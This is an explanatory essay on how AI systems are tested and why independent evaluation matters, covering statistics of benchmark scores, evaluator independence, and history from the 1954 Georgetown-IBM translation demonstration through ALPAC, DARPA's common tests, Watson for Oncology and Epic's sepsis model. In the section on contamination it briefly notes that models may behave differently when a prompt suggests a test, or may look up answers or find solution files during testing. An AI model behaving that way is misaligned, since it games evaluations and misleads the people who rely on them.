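# The shortage of independent evaluations of AI in public debate, and why it matters

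## What makes a test of an AI system independent

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system does under stated conditions. Companies, universities and government institutes run evaluations to learn how well a system writes software or answers medical questions, and how easily someone can get it to do harm. Many of them test large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply to a request, or "prompt". The public sees the results in launch announcements, ranked tables of models, news stories, and system cards, which are documents that companies publish alongside a model to report their tests and the risks they know about.

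The company that builds and sells an AI model usually also tests it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. This raises two questions. Does public debate about AI rest on developers' claims, or do outsiders check enough of them to matter? If it does rest on those claims, how does that affect the judgement of the users, buyers, investors and lawmakers who have to decide how far to trust the technology? People use "tested", "independent" and "can do" loosely, so these terms need defining before either question can be answered.

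### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. People differ on how to distinguish a benchmark from an evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls any set of tasks for a model an evaluation. It notes that others use "benchmark" for the single test and "evaluation" for the whole activity. In August 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, was still asking the public to comment on its definitions of testing and evaluation in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

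Capability is what a system can do at its best under test conditions, while reliability is how often it does a task correctly in ordinary use. Evaluators create part of the gap between them on purpose. To find a model's upper limit, they rewrite prompts, let it reason for longer, or give it several attempts and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the results are a poor guide for someone who will ask only once. For example, a model that gets a question right half the time has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in five independent attempts.

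Even with one attempt per question, two very different products can both score 80%. One model answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly every time and always fails the other 40, so its users can learn what not to use it for. Another has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so it would answer any given question correctly five times in a row only about a third of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) emphasizes this distinction, drawing on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also point out that, whatever the trend, 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but fall well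 short for a system that acts alone.

### From a score to "the model can do X"

Suppose a company announces that its new model can answer questions about income tax, based on a benchmark where it answered 160 of 200 questions correctly. To draw the company's conclusion from this result, a reader has to assume that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, that such questions resemble what taxpayers ask, that the model had not already seen the answers, and that the model tested is the one on sale. Simple statistics can help with only the first of these assumptions.

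Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the method. Treat the 200 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Let p be the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The standard error, which measures how far the score would typically wander from one draw to the next, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about 5.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh 200 questions and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true rate on the whole pool. Halving the margin takes 800 questions.

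The margin of error matters most when a company claims to lead. Suppose a rival model scores 84% on the same questions. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which narrows the margin when both tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it falls to about 5.3 points, which is still more than the gap, so this test can't show which model is better. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

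The simple formula can also give too small a margin. Benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss them together. In the extreme case, the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then provides only 40 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin grows to about 12 points. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

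*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the simple formula for the margin of error on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula would give a model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly a margin of zero, which is absurd. At 160 out of 200, the flaw has little effect. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable for small samples, runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the simple formula's result.

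It also matters which kind of accuracy the evaluator means. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions like them. The 5.5-point margin is for generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report a single figure without saying which kind they mean.

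### What the margin leaves out

A test score can be calculated correctly even if the questions are useless. A tax benchmark, for example, might consist of tidy multiple-choice items from an accountancy exam, while real taxpayers forget to mention the fact that matters and ask two things at once. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside test conditions. External validation checks this directly by testing the system on data and in places its developer did not choose.

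Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly, but that people still rely on them in marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debate. They cite a count, up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate a score. Suppose 50 of the 200 tax questions were on a public website included in the training data, and the model reproduced all 50 answers. It got 110 of the other 150 right, or 73%, so the announced 80% overstates its performance on unseen questions. The 95% interval does not account for this. Evaluators can keep their questions private, and in July 2026 NIST launched a programme to test models on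 hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secrecy does not prevent every problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns of models that search for answers online during the test or find a solution file left in the testing environment.

The system tested may also differ from the one people use. Companies that host the same model can set a shorter limit on the text it takes in or store its numbers at lower precision, which can materially change its abilities. Testers may have run it with safeguards off or with more reasoning time than a paying customer gets. A model can also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a finding should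 apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that a new version calls for a new assessment.

### Who runs the test

Someone has to choose the 200 questions, decide what counts as a correct answer and write up the result. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places evaluators on a spectrum of independence with three positions.

In a first-party evaluation, the company that built the system runs the test and reports the results. The company has the best access to the system and can test it before release, but it also has a conflict of interest because it decides which results to publish. Kalkar and colleagues still accept that internal testing is sometimes enough. They suggest that a model used to screen job applicants may warrant an independent check, while the same model used to draft emails may not.

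In a contracted evaluation, or second-party evaluation, an outside body tests the system under an agreement with the developer. The evaluator can get access that outsiders rarely have, and what it gives up in return depends on the contract. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. A recent variant is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside an AI company with access similar to that of its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this arrangement in September 2026. Whether such a tester counts as independent depends on who picks the tests and who can withhold the findings.

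In an independent, or third-party, evaluation, outside authors choose the method, interpret the results and publish without the developer's undue influence. Longpre and colleagues argue that this has benefits besides avoiding a conflict of interest. Far more potential testers work outside the companies than inside them, and these outsiders bring expertise and perspectives that the companies lack and can react quickly when a problem appears.

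The label "third-party" is a weak guide to whether an evaluation is independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes employees of the same company who work on other teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, uses it for assessments that can confirm its members' safety claims or supplement their expertise. If the developer hires the assessor and sets the terms, the evaluation is contracted, even if the report calls it "third-party".

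### The conditions of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied African and international testing projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Their first condition for independence is that evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. Being an outsider is therefore not enough, since a university lab with no ties to the developer can still depend heavily on a cloud company.

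Evaluators also need enough money and computing power to run tests and repeat them. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free.

The remaining condition is continuity, the institution's ability to keep the work going. Without it, an evaluator may publish a sound result about a model that customers stop using a few months later, and have no results for its successor.

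Researchers can be free to run and publish a test as they choose but lack the means to repeat it, as an invented case shows. Four university researchers decide to check the tax model. They write their own questions, mark the answers themselves and publish without showing the company a draft. But they reach the model through free credits from the developer, which expire after six months. In the seventh month the company releases a new version and says it has fixed the errors, but the researchers cannot afford to check. Now suppose the company offers them five years of access on condition that it approves each paper before publication. They could repeat the test as often as they liked, but it would no longer be worth repeating because the company could block unfavourable results.

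Adan and colleagues treat all of the conditions as necessary, which is stricter than ordinary usage. One could object that this makes capacity part of independence, when a journalist who buys a subscription, tests a chatbot once and prints the result is surely independent of the company, however small the budget. That seems right for a single finding. But the stricter definition is more useful for judging whether society has an ongoing check on developers, since their latest claims go untested if the check lapses whenever a new model comes out.

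An independent test can still be poor, and a developer's claim about its own product can still be true. Miller wrote the guide to error bars while working at Anthropic, and that does not make its formulas less valid. Suppose a critic with complete freedom tests the tax model through a cheap reseller that cuts long documents short, asks 20 questions with one poorly written prompt, gets 13 right answers and publishes the headline "65%, not 80%". The Wilson interval for 13 out of 20 runs from 43% to 82%, which includes the company's 80%, so the result does not contradict its claim. The reseller's version may also differ from the product the company described.

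Evaluators have few settled rules for catching such errors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The British government's testing institute, UK AISI, thinks independent evaluations can verify companies' claims about capabilities and safety, but that the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe. Readers can judge a result better when the evaluator publishes the method, the exact configuration of the system, the uncertainty and the known limits. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends disclosing enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it, which is a fair standard for both companies and their critics.

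## Public demonstrations and the first outside tests, 1954 to the 1990s

On 7 January 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English before an audience of reporters, scientists and government officials. Linguists at Georgetown University in Washington had written the rules it followed. Most newspaper readers had never heard of a computer working with words rather than numbers, and the story made front pages across the United States. Twelve years passed before a committee with no translation system to sell published a careful comparison of machine and human translations. By then the American government had spent millions of dollars on machine translation.

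### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He had little patience for theory and wanted a working experiment, however small. Hutchins reconstructs how Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin prepared it in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. They chose mostly short statements about organic chemistry, plus about a dozen sentences on general topics, and built a dictionary of 250 items that covered only what those sentences needed. Newspapers reported a vocabulary of 250 words, but it was smaller because many of the items were stems or endings.

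Six rules told the computer when to swap two words, which of two English equivalents to choose and when to leave something out. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". A code on the stem sent the computer to the next item, the word's ending. The ending *-a* carried the code 222, which led the computer to choose "angle", while *-ya* carried 221, which led it to choose "coal". The ending *-a* also had its own English equivalent, "of", which another rule put before the noun to give "of angle".

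The program did translate, in a sense, but its makers had simplified the task. No dictionary item had more than two English equivalents. The dictionary stored each verb whole, so the program did not have to analyse verb endings. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins (2004) concludes that, with a larger dictionary, the program could have handled more chemistry sentences if they followed the same patterns. The same was not true of the general sentences, because Garvin had devised codes specifically to make them translate correctly.

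The audience could not tell the two kinds apart. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), Georgetown's own linguists submitted the Russian sentences, so visitors saw only how the machine handled material that its makers had prepared for. Newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve of the sentences in total. They preferred general ones, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", which read better in a newspaper than a line about crude oil. Garvin published a list of 49 sentences thirteen years later.

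IBM called the result "an unqualified success", and many reporters copied its release word for word. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported on the front page of the New York Times that the machine had produced good English without human help and that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words it could store. He did give the size of the vocabulary in his second paragraph. IBM's release gave the printer's speed as two and a half lines per second and the computer's as six or seven seconds per sentence. The Christian Science Monitor used the printer's speed, but Newsweek (1954) wrote that specialists found the machine "disappointingly slow".

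Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he compared the event to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers made their first flights. But he also predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", translation by computer in important areas of several languages might well be "an accomplished fact". Kenny (1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, printed both the warning and the forecast. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told reporters that the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Dostert thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words and, according to Ubell (1954) in the New York Herald Tribune, expected machines that could read printed Russian within three to five years. Ubell added a prediction that the computer would eventually work out which meaning of "taxi" and "apron"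 a sentence called for. Hutchins found no sign that Dostert or Garvin had said this, and suspects that Ubell made it up.

Other researchers in the field were scornful. They disliked seeing research announced in newspapers, and some thought the computer had simply printed whole sentences stored in its memory. The rules show that it had not, but the critics were right that the demonstration revealed little about translation in general, and Georgetown's researchers soon agreed. In June 1956 the university received a large grant, officially from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's main purpose was to attract money for research, and by that measure the demonstration succeeded.

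### How Carroll compared human and machine translations

Ten years after the demonstration, three American agencies were paying for machine translation research and hearing conflicting opinions about its prospects, so they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist, and two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field. The committee soon found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of any translation, whether by a person or a machine. The psychologist, John Carroll of Harvard, set out to create one with the committee's money.

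Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, used six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics called *Machine and Thought*. One was a published and supposedly careful human translation, two were rapid human translations, and three came from different computer programs. He chose four passages on different subjects and drew 36 sentences at random from each, for a total of 144 sentences, each in six versions.

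He wanted to measure both intelligibility and fidelity. Intelligibility is how easily a reader can understand the English, whether or not it is correct. Fidelity is how well the English preserves the meaning of the Russian. A fluent translation can reverse the meaning, so a test that measured only intelligibility might give it a high score.

To make the intelligibility scale, Carroll sorted about 200 practice sentences into nine piles, adjusting them until the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal. He then wrote a description of each pile. A sentence that scored 9 read like ordinary text. One that scored 5 conveyed the general idea "only after considerable study", and one that scored 1 could not be understood however long the reader studied it.

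He measured fidelity indirectly. A rater read the translated sentence, then the original, and scored from 0 to 9 how much the original added to the meaning. High scores meant poor fidelity, and a 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning. A 0 meant that the translator had supplied information that the Russian sentence left out.

Two groups of 18 people did the rating. The first were Harvard students of science or mathematics who knew no Russian and had scored at least 700 on the verbal part of the college entrance test. Carroll gave them a reference translation by two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages to use in place of the original. He had planned to use the published translation but found misleading passages in it. The second group could read Russian, most of them as graduate students or teachers of the language, and they compared the English directly with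 the original.

Carroll then made six sets, each with all 144 sentences in random order, and rotated the translations so that every set contained a different version of any given sentence. Three people from each group rated each set. No one saw the same sentence twice or could use the surrounding text to guess its meaning. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the sentences, but not which. They practised for an hour on 30 other sentences, then rated the set for intelligibility in three sessions of about 90 minutes, using a stopwatch to time themselves on each sentence.

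The students' mean scores, which Carroll gave in a shorter account for the committee, were as follows.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, rapid (first) | 8.21 |
| Human, rapid (second) | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

The best machine translation scored 1.64 points below the worst human one. Chance can hardly explain a gap that large. Carroll calculated that even a smaller test, with 36 sentences and three raters for each, would have a standard error of about 0.17 points, and he had used four times as many sentences. The test could not distinguish program A from program B, however, or the published translation from the better of the rapid ones. The average fidelity scores followed almost exactly the same pattern as the intelligibility scores. The Russian readers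 also rated all the human translations above all the machine ones, and both groups took about twice as long to read and rate the machine sentences.

One sentence in the reference translation reads: "What degree of automation now allows us to call a given mechanism an automaton?" Program A's version began "What kind of degree of automation give/let at present right/law", with alternatives printed wherever the program could not select one. The students gave Program A's version 3.67 for intelligibility and needed 18 seconds on average. They gave one of the rapid human translations 8.67 and needed less than six seconds.

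But some machine translations were more accurate than the human ones. One of the original sentences says that not every machine can be called an automaton. The published human translation, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", reads smoothly but is wrong. The students gave it 8.33 for intelligibility, then 5.67 on the second scale, which measured how much the original added to the translation. Program A's version, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", was clumsier and scored 7.00 for intelligibility, but its 2.00 on the second scale means that the original added almost nothing. Anyone who wanted to make machine translation look good, or human translators look bad, could have filled a newspaper column with sentences like this, but Carroll drew his sentences at random.

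The test presented sentences out of context, so it could not show whether readers would understand a translation better with a whole page. Carroll also dropped any sentence that a translator had carelessly left out or cut short, reasoning that an employer could deal with carelessness in other ways. That probably made the human translators look slightly better, though not by enough to explain their lead over the machines.

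### The committee's verdict and its critics

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) cited Carroll's scores as well as tests by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read Russian scientific texts in translation and answered questions about them. In physics, readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In the earth sciences, they were also 21% slower, and their comprehension was 25% lower.

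Human editing improved the output but removed most of the reason for using a machine. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations that its staff had corrected, while outside translators charged $33. The committee also found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

ALPAC concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" without human editing, and that none was in immediate prospect. As evidence, it printed recent space biology translations from four systems, in which guinea pigs were called "maritime piglets", followed by eleven of the chemistry sentences from 1954, which were much easier to read. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

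The ALPAC report still supported work on computers and language. It recommended that the government pay for basic research in linguistics, better ways to evaluate translations, and tools such as automatic glossaries for human translators. In a letter published with the report, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. But according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and substantial American funding for it stopped for about twenty years.

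Hutchins himself qualifies this account. Georgetown's project had received no funding since 1963, and several others had closed before the committee reported, while a few continued into the 1970s. Hutchins also disputes the committee's well-known figure of $20 million for government spending over ten years. The figure included money for computer equipment and for linguistic research with little connection to translation, and he puts the true amount for American machine translation research at perhaps $12 to $13 million.

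Hutchins has two more serious objections. ALPAC looked only at translation from Russian into English, and only at the needs of the American government and its scientists. American scientists could already read most of the world's research in English, so the country had unusually little use for machine translation. Companies that traded abroad had different needs, and so did governments in Europe and Japan, where research continued. Hutchins also thinks it was unfair to compare the four systems with the demonstration of 1954, because they had to translate a text they had not been prepared for, while the older program only had to translate the sentences it was built for. Two of the four systems were also still experimental, which the committee did not mention.

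These objections do not affect Carroll's measurements, which showed that the three programs produced worse English than the three human translations. They concern how far anyone should generalise from that result. A test on one Russian book could show that the systems of the mid-1960s translated scientific Russian poorly, but not that nobody would find a rough translation useful or that better systems were a long way off. The committee was more careful about future systems than its reputation suggests. It thought a sudden breakthrough "very unlikely", but it also quoted Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day.

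### From "glamour and deceit" to common tests

Pierce next criticised speech recognition in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a letter published in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America in 1969. He compared the field's appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into petrol or extracting gold from the sea. He complained that researchers built impressive systems but learned little from them, and that glamour and deceit blinded them as much as their funders.

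Similar habits survived in other parts of the field for years. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe a cycle during the AI boom of the late 1970s and after, when Kenneth Church was a graduate student. Researchers would promise a funding agency more than they had last time, declare the problem solved when the money ran out, and then propose something more ambitious. By 1988, colleagues were telling Church not to bother with labelling words as nouns or verbs, because the field had already declared all of grammar solved. He still presented a program that did the labelling, and was surprised that people were pleased to see something that worked and could stand up to a test.

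By the mid-1980s the boom had collapsed, and American agencies were reluctant to pay for research on speech and language. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, restored funding by building the research around evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. DARPA wanted protection against the problems Pierce had complained about, and from 1987 it organised most of its speech and language research around what people now call the common task method.

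DARPA set a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about air travel, and every team received the same training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts. The standards agency NIST held back a second set of recordings for the test. Each team ran its system on those recordings and sent in the output. NIST scored all the output with the same formula and published every team's results. The cycle then repeated, often with harder material.

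Each of these steps removed a freedom that Dostert and Garvin had in 1954. A team could no longer choose the test sentences, write rules to fit them, pick a flattering measure after seeing its results, or withhold a year's poor results. The method also helped newcomers enter the field, since a small laboratory could compete without first collecting its own recordings.

DARPA and NIST ran similar programmes for searching documents and extracting facts from news reports. When DARPA returned to machine translation in the early 1990s, it had people judge how much of the meaning each passage preserved and how fluent each sentence was, much as Carroll had done. It added a comprehension test in the style of a college entrance exam.

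Many researchers disliked these tests at first. Church and Hestness recall that papers on language technology rarely had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s, but that ten years later few lacked one. The benchmarks that AI companies quote today descend from these tests.

### Word error rate

For speech recognition, the fixed score was the word error rate. NIST compared the system's output with a reference text, which is a correct transcript of what the speaker said. There are three ways to get a word wrong. The system can put a different word in its place (a substitution), leave it out (a deletion), or add a word that nobody said (an insertion). If S, D and I are the numbers of each, and N is the number of words in the reference text, then

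WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says, "Show me all the morning flights from Boston to Denver that leave before ten and have a stop in Chicago." The system transcribes "Boston" as "Austin", drops "the", and adds an "a" before "ten". That is one substitution, one deletion and one insertion in a 20-word sentence, so the word error rate is 3/20, or 15%.

Scoring software first lines up the two texts in the way that requires the fewest corrections, so that one missing word does not make every later word count as wrong. The formula counts words the system inserted as well as words it missed, so the rate can exceed 100%. If a caller says "yes please" and the system adds three words, the rate is 150%.

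With a shared score, everyone could see whether the technology was improving. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, reported a significant improvement in speech recognition since the 1980s. The competing teams had also converged on one technique, hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Faster computers account for part of the improvement, so it does not show how much the testing itself contributed. The gains continued, and in October 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9%, or about one word in 17, on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations from the early 1990s that researchers still used as a standard test.

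Several companies were by then reporting word error rates on Switchboard within the range by which human transcribers disagree. Church and Hestness warn against concluding that the machines had become as good as people. When two people transcribe a mumbled word differently, the difference may be a matter of opinion. A computer can differ from the reference text just as often and still make mistakes that no person would make, but both kinds of difference count equally toward the word error rate.

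NIST also published less flattering results from the other programmes, which a company announcing a product would have been unlikely to lead with. In document search, precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) had levelled off at 30 to 40% under ordinary conditions by 2001, according to Sparck Jones. Systems that extracted facts from news reports scored around 50%.

### What the common tests left out

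Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had worked on testing search systems for decades, and she thought DARPA's approach was valuable for developing the underlying technology. But she objected that people had started to treat the scores as a measure of how useful a system was, and advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role." The tests made strong assumptions about what users wanted and mostly did not involve them.

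In the flight enquiry, mistaking "Boston" for "Austin" sends the caller to the wrong airport, while dropping "the" does no harm, yet each adds five points to the error rate. Sparck Jones gave a similar case in which a system recognises only part of a caller's first question, asks a sensible follow-up, and finds the right flights in the same number of turns as a system that recognised every word. The caller would not notice the difference, but the first system would have a much worse score. Small words also hardly matter to someone searching recorded speech, because search systems discard most of them.

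In her example for document search, a person wants to read about modern laser printing, and a system finds two relevant documents whose useful paragraphs say nearly the same thing. The standard measure counts two successes, although the reader learns little from the second. She thought fact extraction had a deeper problem, because the organisers had never said what the facts were for. An analyst who wants an alert about a company may not care exactly how the system identifies it, but confusing two companies could cause serious trouble for someone keeping a formal database.

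The tests arguably worked because they were narrow. A test with real users is slow and expensive, and two laboratories that study different users will get results that nobody can compare. Sparck Jones accepted that bringing in users would be much harder, but she thought several of these technologies were now mature enough to justify the effort, and that people would learn less and less from chasing another percentage point on the old measures.

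The sponsors also noticed the problem. Church and Hestness call it "Godfrey's Gap", after Jack Godfrey, who observed that systems did far better on the standard academic tests than on the tasks that government and industry wanted done. This is a failure of external validity, in the terms of Section 1. A hospital cannot tell from a low error rate on one collection of telephone calls how well the same software will transcribe a doctor dictating in a noisy ward.

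For the public, the common task method was still a great improvement on 1954, when reporters had a press release and a machine that translated sentences its makers had picked. In 1995, a reporter who wanted to know whether computers could transcribe speech could look up results from an agency that had no product to sell. The developers had not chosen the test recordings, and the results listed the losers beside the winners.

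But DARPA had designed the tests for researchers and the officials who funded them. The entrants were largely research systems, so their scores were only an indirect guide to the dictation software on sale. Computer buyers had better information. In 1988 a group of engineers founded SPEC, which provided standard programs for comparing the speed of machines from different manufacturers, and manufacturers came to report their results routinely. Companies that sold speech or language software had no similar practice, and no law required them to submit a product to NIST before they advertised it.

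## Products sold before outsiders had tested them, 2011 to 2021

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in front of about 15 million viewers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The match was a fairer test than the translation demonstration of 1954, because the show's writers wrote the clues and IBM had not seen them. But it only tested how well Watson played *Jeopardy!* Three years later, IBM was selling a product, also called Watson, that recommended treatments to cancer doctors, and no independent study had examined how well it did that.

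### Watson for Oncology

IBM advertised Watson in television commercials with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. Much of the press was hopeful too, and Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer* cites the headline "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson". One IBM sales representative said the cancer product, Watson for Oncology, could identify "even new approaches" to care. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology.

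In September 2017, the health news site STAT published an investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The reporters found that IBM had not run a clinical trial of the product or let outside scientists review it. The only studies were conference abstracts. All but one came from a paying customer, included IBM staff as authors, or both.

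A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided which treatments suited which patients, and trained Watson to make the same choices. Watson searched the medical journals only for articles to show alongside its recommendations, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. Some customers misunderstood this, including the head of a New Jersey hospital group, who believed that the database held treatments from around the world and showed which had worked best.

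Most of the studies measured concordance, which is how often Watson and a hospital's own doctors recommended the same treatment. In an unpublished Danish study, they agreed in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. Since Watson repeated the preferences of one New York hospital, these figures largely measure how closely local doctors followed that hospital's practice. They do not show whether Watson's recommendations were right or helped patients. To find that out, researchers would have had to compare what happened to patients treated with and without Watson.

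IBM replied that it had presented data at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals, that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before its release, and that hospitals could adapt it to local practice. Andrew Norden, who had just left a senior health post at IBM, argued that doctors accept many practices without a randomised trial, and asked whether anyone had run one on parachutes. But jumping without a parachute is almost always fatal, whereas most patients without Watson still have an oncologist. Norden's argument is stronger for a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those patients may well have benefited, but no published study had measured that either.

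Later studies still mostly measured agreement between Watson and doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Jie, Zhiying and Li, 2021) pooled nine of them, with 2,463 patients. In 81.5% of cases, the doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. In 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, so the company knew of problems that its customers could not have read about in any published study. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to an investment firm.

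### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a model that gives every patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

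Epic's documents for customers reported an AUC, or "area under the curve", of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used Epic's sepsis prediction model, published what they described as its first independent validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

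The gap arose largely because Epic and the Michigan team had different ideas of what the model should predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

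The Michigan hospital had set the model to alert staff at a score of 6 or higher. The following table shows the study's main counts, some of which also appear in NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

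The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them (12%).

Most of the alerts were false because sepsis is rare. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and only 17% of the others, but there were 14 times as many others. If s is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, f the share of other patients who trigger one, and p the share of all patients who have sepsis, then

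share of alerts that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)) = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, its 6,128 false alarms would still have made up 71% of its alerts. But in a ward where half the patients had sepsis, about two in three of the same model's alerts would have been correct.

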